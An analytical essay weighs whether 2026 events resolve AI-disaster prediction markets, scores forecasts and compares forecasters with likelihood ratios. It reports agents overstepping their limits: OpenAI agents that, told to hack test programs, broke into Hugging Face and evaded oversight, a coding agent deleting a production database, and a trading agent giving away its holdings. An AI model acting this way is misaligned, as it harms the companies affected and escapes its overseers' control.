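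Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of betting, and the site combines them. Its forecasters did well on early questions with short deadlines. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave this about a 1% chance, and it did not happen. In autumn 2025, though, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

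Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had a result similar to the infrastructure question's. Its 132 forecasters put the chance of such an attack before 2025 at less than 1%, and the answer was no. These two results are only mild evidence of skill, since many people would have given both questions low probabilities.

The 80% forecast covers about six years, so it is less alarming next to Manifold's 25% than it sounds. It is equivalent to a constant risk of about 23% a year, which is close to Manifold's 18.5% for 2026. If the forecasters expected the risk to grow as people gave AI more responsibility, their figure for 2026 would be below 23%.

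A survey of specialists gives much lower odds for the next few years, though for a different event. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in May and June 2026 gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate forecasting, gave 70%, and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly 16% by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

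Different thresholds explain part of the gap with Metaculus. A $6 billion theft with no deaths would meet Metaculus's dollar threshold but fall far short of the survey's. The survey's death threshold is lower, however, so the difference in dollars may not explain the whole gap. The specialists most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

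### Binance and Hugging Face under the main rules

Eterevsky's rules require both a large loss and a close causal link to AI. The two biggest events of 2026 fail different parts of these rules.

| Requirement | Binance theft | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths | Met: about $6.3 billion, or roughly $3.5 billion if Binance recovers all the frozen money | Not shown: no published loss figure and no deaths |
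| A single event | Met | Probably met |
| A sufficiently advanced AI, not ordinary software | Unclear: published accounts do not describe the tool | Met |
| A direct result of the AI's decisions, actions or output | Doubtful: the AI tool helped with one stage of a plan made by people | Met |
| Would not have happened without the AI | Probably not met | Met |

Eterevsky's comments make it less likely that the Binance theft would count toward a yes. He uses a bomb to illustrate the difference between an AI that leads an attack and one that only assists. He would not count an ordinary bomb that terrorists built with ChatGPT but could have built from a manual, but he would count a new type that ChatGPT invented and that made a much bigger explosion possible. The Binance hackers kept control of the operation and mostly used familiar methods, so their theft resembles the ordinary bomb.

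It is unclear how much the tool contributed. If an investigation found that the hackers could not have reached the wallet developers without it, the attack would meet the requirement that it depended on AI, but it might still not meet the requirement that AI led it. Eterevsky could then resolve 2026 as "N/A", as he said he would for a year with a borderline event and no clear one. That would cancel the bets and leave no outcome to score. He also suggested he might resolve a borderline year to 50%.

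Human oversight raises similar doubts. When a trader asked about a disaster in which people had failed to make the checks on an AI that their contract required, Eterevsky called it "a clear YES". But according to a reply about the CrowdStrike software failure, it would be hard to put the whole blame on an AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted its faulty code. The earlier example of a bank's engineer who approves an agent's bad update is therefore less clearly a yes than the main text of the rules suggests.

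By contrast, AI clearly led the Hugging Face intrusion, but the known damage is too small. Eterevsky's examples include an AI-led cyberattack that causes a significant outage or leak, but he still requires $1 billion in damage. The answer is provisionally no, and only a surprising disclosure about costs would change it.

### The same events under the other rules

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to satisfying the $100 million market. That market's rules cover an AI system that acts in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight or does harm autonomously. OpenAI's agents did all three. The rules exclude a system "operating as designed", but this exclusion probably does not apply. One could argue that it does because OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent and told them to hack, but OpenAI had told them to hack the test programs, not another company.

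The obstacle is again the amount of damage, which must be quantifiable, directly attributable to the AI and publicly documented by 31 December. Neither Hugging Face's request for computing power nor OpenAI's decision to delay training provides such a figure. A court filing in California's lawsuit could still contain one before the deadline, but otherwise the answer is no.

According to a note on the page, an AI wrote this market's description, which is looser than Eterevsky's rules. The description counts "economic harm from market disruptions", and its background section mentions a chatbot's mistake that cut a company's market value by $100 billion. Eterevsky excludes that kind of loss. A fall in share prices after a serious loss of control could therefore resolve the smaller market to yes and his to no.

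The market's sources also include the AI Incident Database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July. With that much coverage, it would probably record a large incident, but an entry doesn't establish how much the incident cost.

The Binance theft does not count on this market because the rules exclude misuse by humans. It also fails the "major company" rules. These require that company insiders activated the agent without meaning to harm the company, which may be true of Binance's own tool. But the instructions given to the agent must also be harmless, and the hackers' were not. The agent must also directly cause the damage, but here the thieves moved the money. It is also unclear whether the tool could run commands, which the market's definition of an agent requires.

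In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI fits these rules best. Its own staff started the agents, which also broke into OpenAI's servers. But OpenAI did not go bankrupt, and no published evidence shows that it lost $1 billion or half its value because of the agents. Hugging Face can't qualify as the victim because outsiders started the agents.

Carlini's rules depend on who is legally or morally at fault. In the Binance case, the thieves are obviously at fault. Fault for the Hugging Face intrusion is more debatable, since California blames OpenAI, but the known damage would fall in the lowest range anyway.

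The Metaculus question also raised doubts about causation while it was still a draft. Its author asked for advice on it in a 2021 forum post, *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* The draft covered events "precipitated by AI", and a commenter asked how much AI a system like the Boeing flight-control software, blamed for more than 100 deaths, would need before a crash counted. The commenter also wanted to separate an AI that behaves unexpectedly from one that works reasonably well but that people use badly. The final wording requires an AI "malfunction", which would probably exclude Binance. The intrusion looks more like a malfunction, but it didn't cause the damage the question requires.

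### The largest known accident

Pure accidents satisfy the rules on causation most easily, but the losses from known ones are far below the thresholds. The largest agent accident with a published figure is a giveaway by Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent built by an OpenAI employee. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) reports that a social media user asked the agent for a small donation and it sent its entire holding of a novelty coin, worth $441,000. That is nearly eight times the $57,000 website deletion. The true loss may have been smaller, because selling that much of a novelty coin can push its price down.

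The agent made the decision and carried it out by itself, so this case would pass Eterevsky's tests of causation if the loss were big enough. Losses would reach $100 million after about 230 such giveaways and $1 billion after about 2,270. Even that many would not make his question resolve yes, because he does not add separate incidents together.

Faulty code has cost more. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) reports that code co-written by Claude Opus 4.6 priced one of a cryptocurrency lending service's coins far too low, which triggered forced sales and a loss of $1.78 million. This loss is less clearly an agent accident, since an AI can help write code without installing it. It is about 560 times too small for the "major company" market, which would also exclude it if a person had approved the code.

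The PocketOS deletion shows a problem with deciding such questions from early reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, the same day Crane announced that the data was back. Someone relying on that entry alone would count a loss that was mostly temporary.

### The Brier scores

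The October forecast of 25% gets a Brier score of (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if nothing qualifies by 31 December, and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if something does. The table gives the scores for the other forecasts that cover 2026, with a constant forecast of 5% for comparison.

| Forecast | Score if no | Score if yes |
|---|---|---|
| Main market, July 2025: 34% | 0.116 | 0.436 |
| Main market, October 2025: 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
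| Main market, 2026 alone: 18.5% | 0.034 | 0.664 |
| Carlini market, $1 billion or 1,000 deaths and above: 15% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Major company, April 2026: 21% | 0.044 | 0.624 |
| Loss of control over $100 million, May 2026: 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| A forecaster who always gives 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

On current evidence, the scores in the middle column apply. They are all much better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always giving 50%. But traders who gave a disaster a 25% chance should have expected an average score of 0.1875, so a year without one gives them a better score than they should have expected.

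The scores also can't show that the October traders were wiser than the July traders. The October traders had an easier question because three more months had passed without a disaster. If Eterevsky chose 50% for a borderline year, the October score would be (0.25 − 0.5)² = 0.0625, the same as for a no.

### How little one quiet year proves

A likelihood ratio is a better way to compare two forecasters after a single outcome. It divides the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability that the other gave to it. Suppose one forecaster gave a disaster 5% and another 25%. If there is no disaster, the ratio is

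0.95 / 0.75 ≈ 1.27,

in favour of the 5% forecaster. If there is a disaster, the ratio is

0.25 / 0.05 = 5,

in favour of the 25% forecaster.

After a quiet year, someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should therefore put about 56% on the 5% forecaster being right, up only slightly from 50%. After one qualifying disaster, they should instead put about 83% on the 25% forecaster. If both forecasters repeated their forecasts every year, and each year's outcome were independent, it would take seven quiet years to favour the 5% forecaster as strongly as one disaster would favour the other.

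The comparison for 2026 alone is weaker still. With 18.5% instead of 25%, a year without a disaster favours the 5% forecaster by only 0.95/0.815, or about 1.17 to 1. Against a forecaster who gave a disaster a 90% chance, it would favour the 5% forecaster by 9.5 to 1.

Yes-or-no outcomes also don't record near misses. The billion-dollar question would resolve to no both in a year with the Hugging Face intrusion and in a year when agents stayed inside their tests. But the intrusion could have caused far larger losses, so it is a reason to raise the odds for 2027, even though the no result is a reason to lower them slightly.
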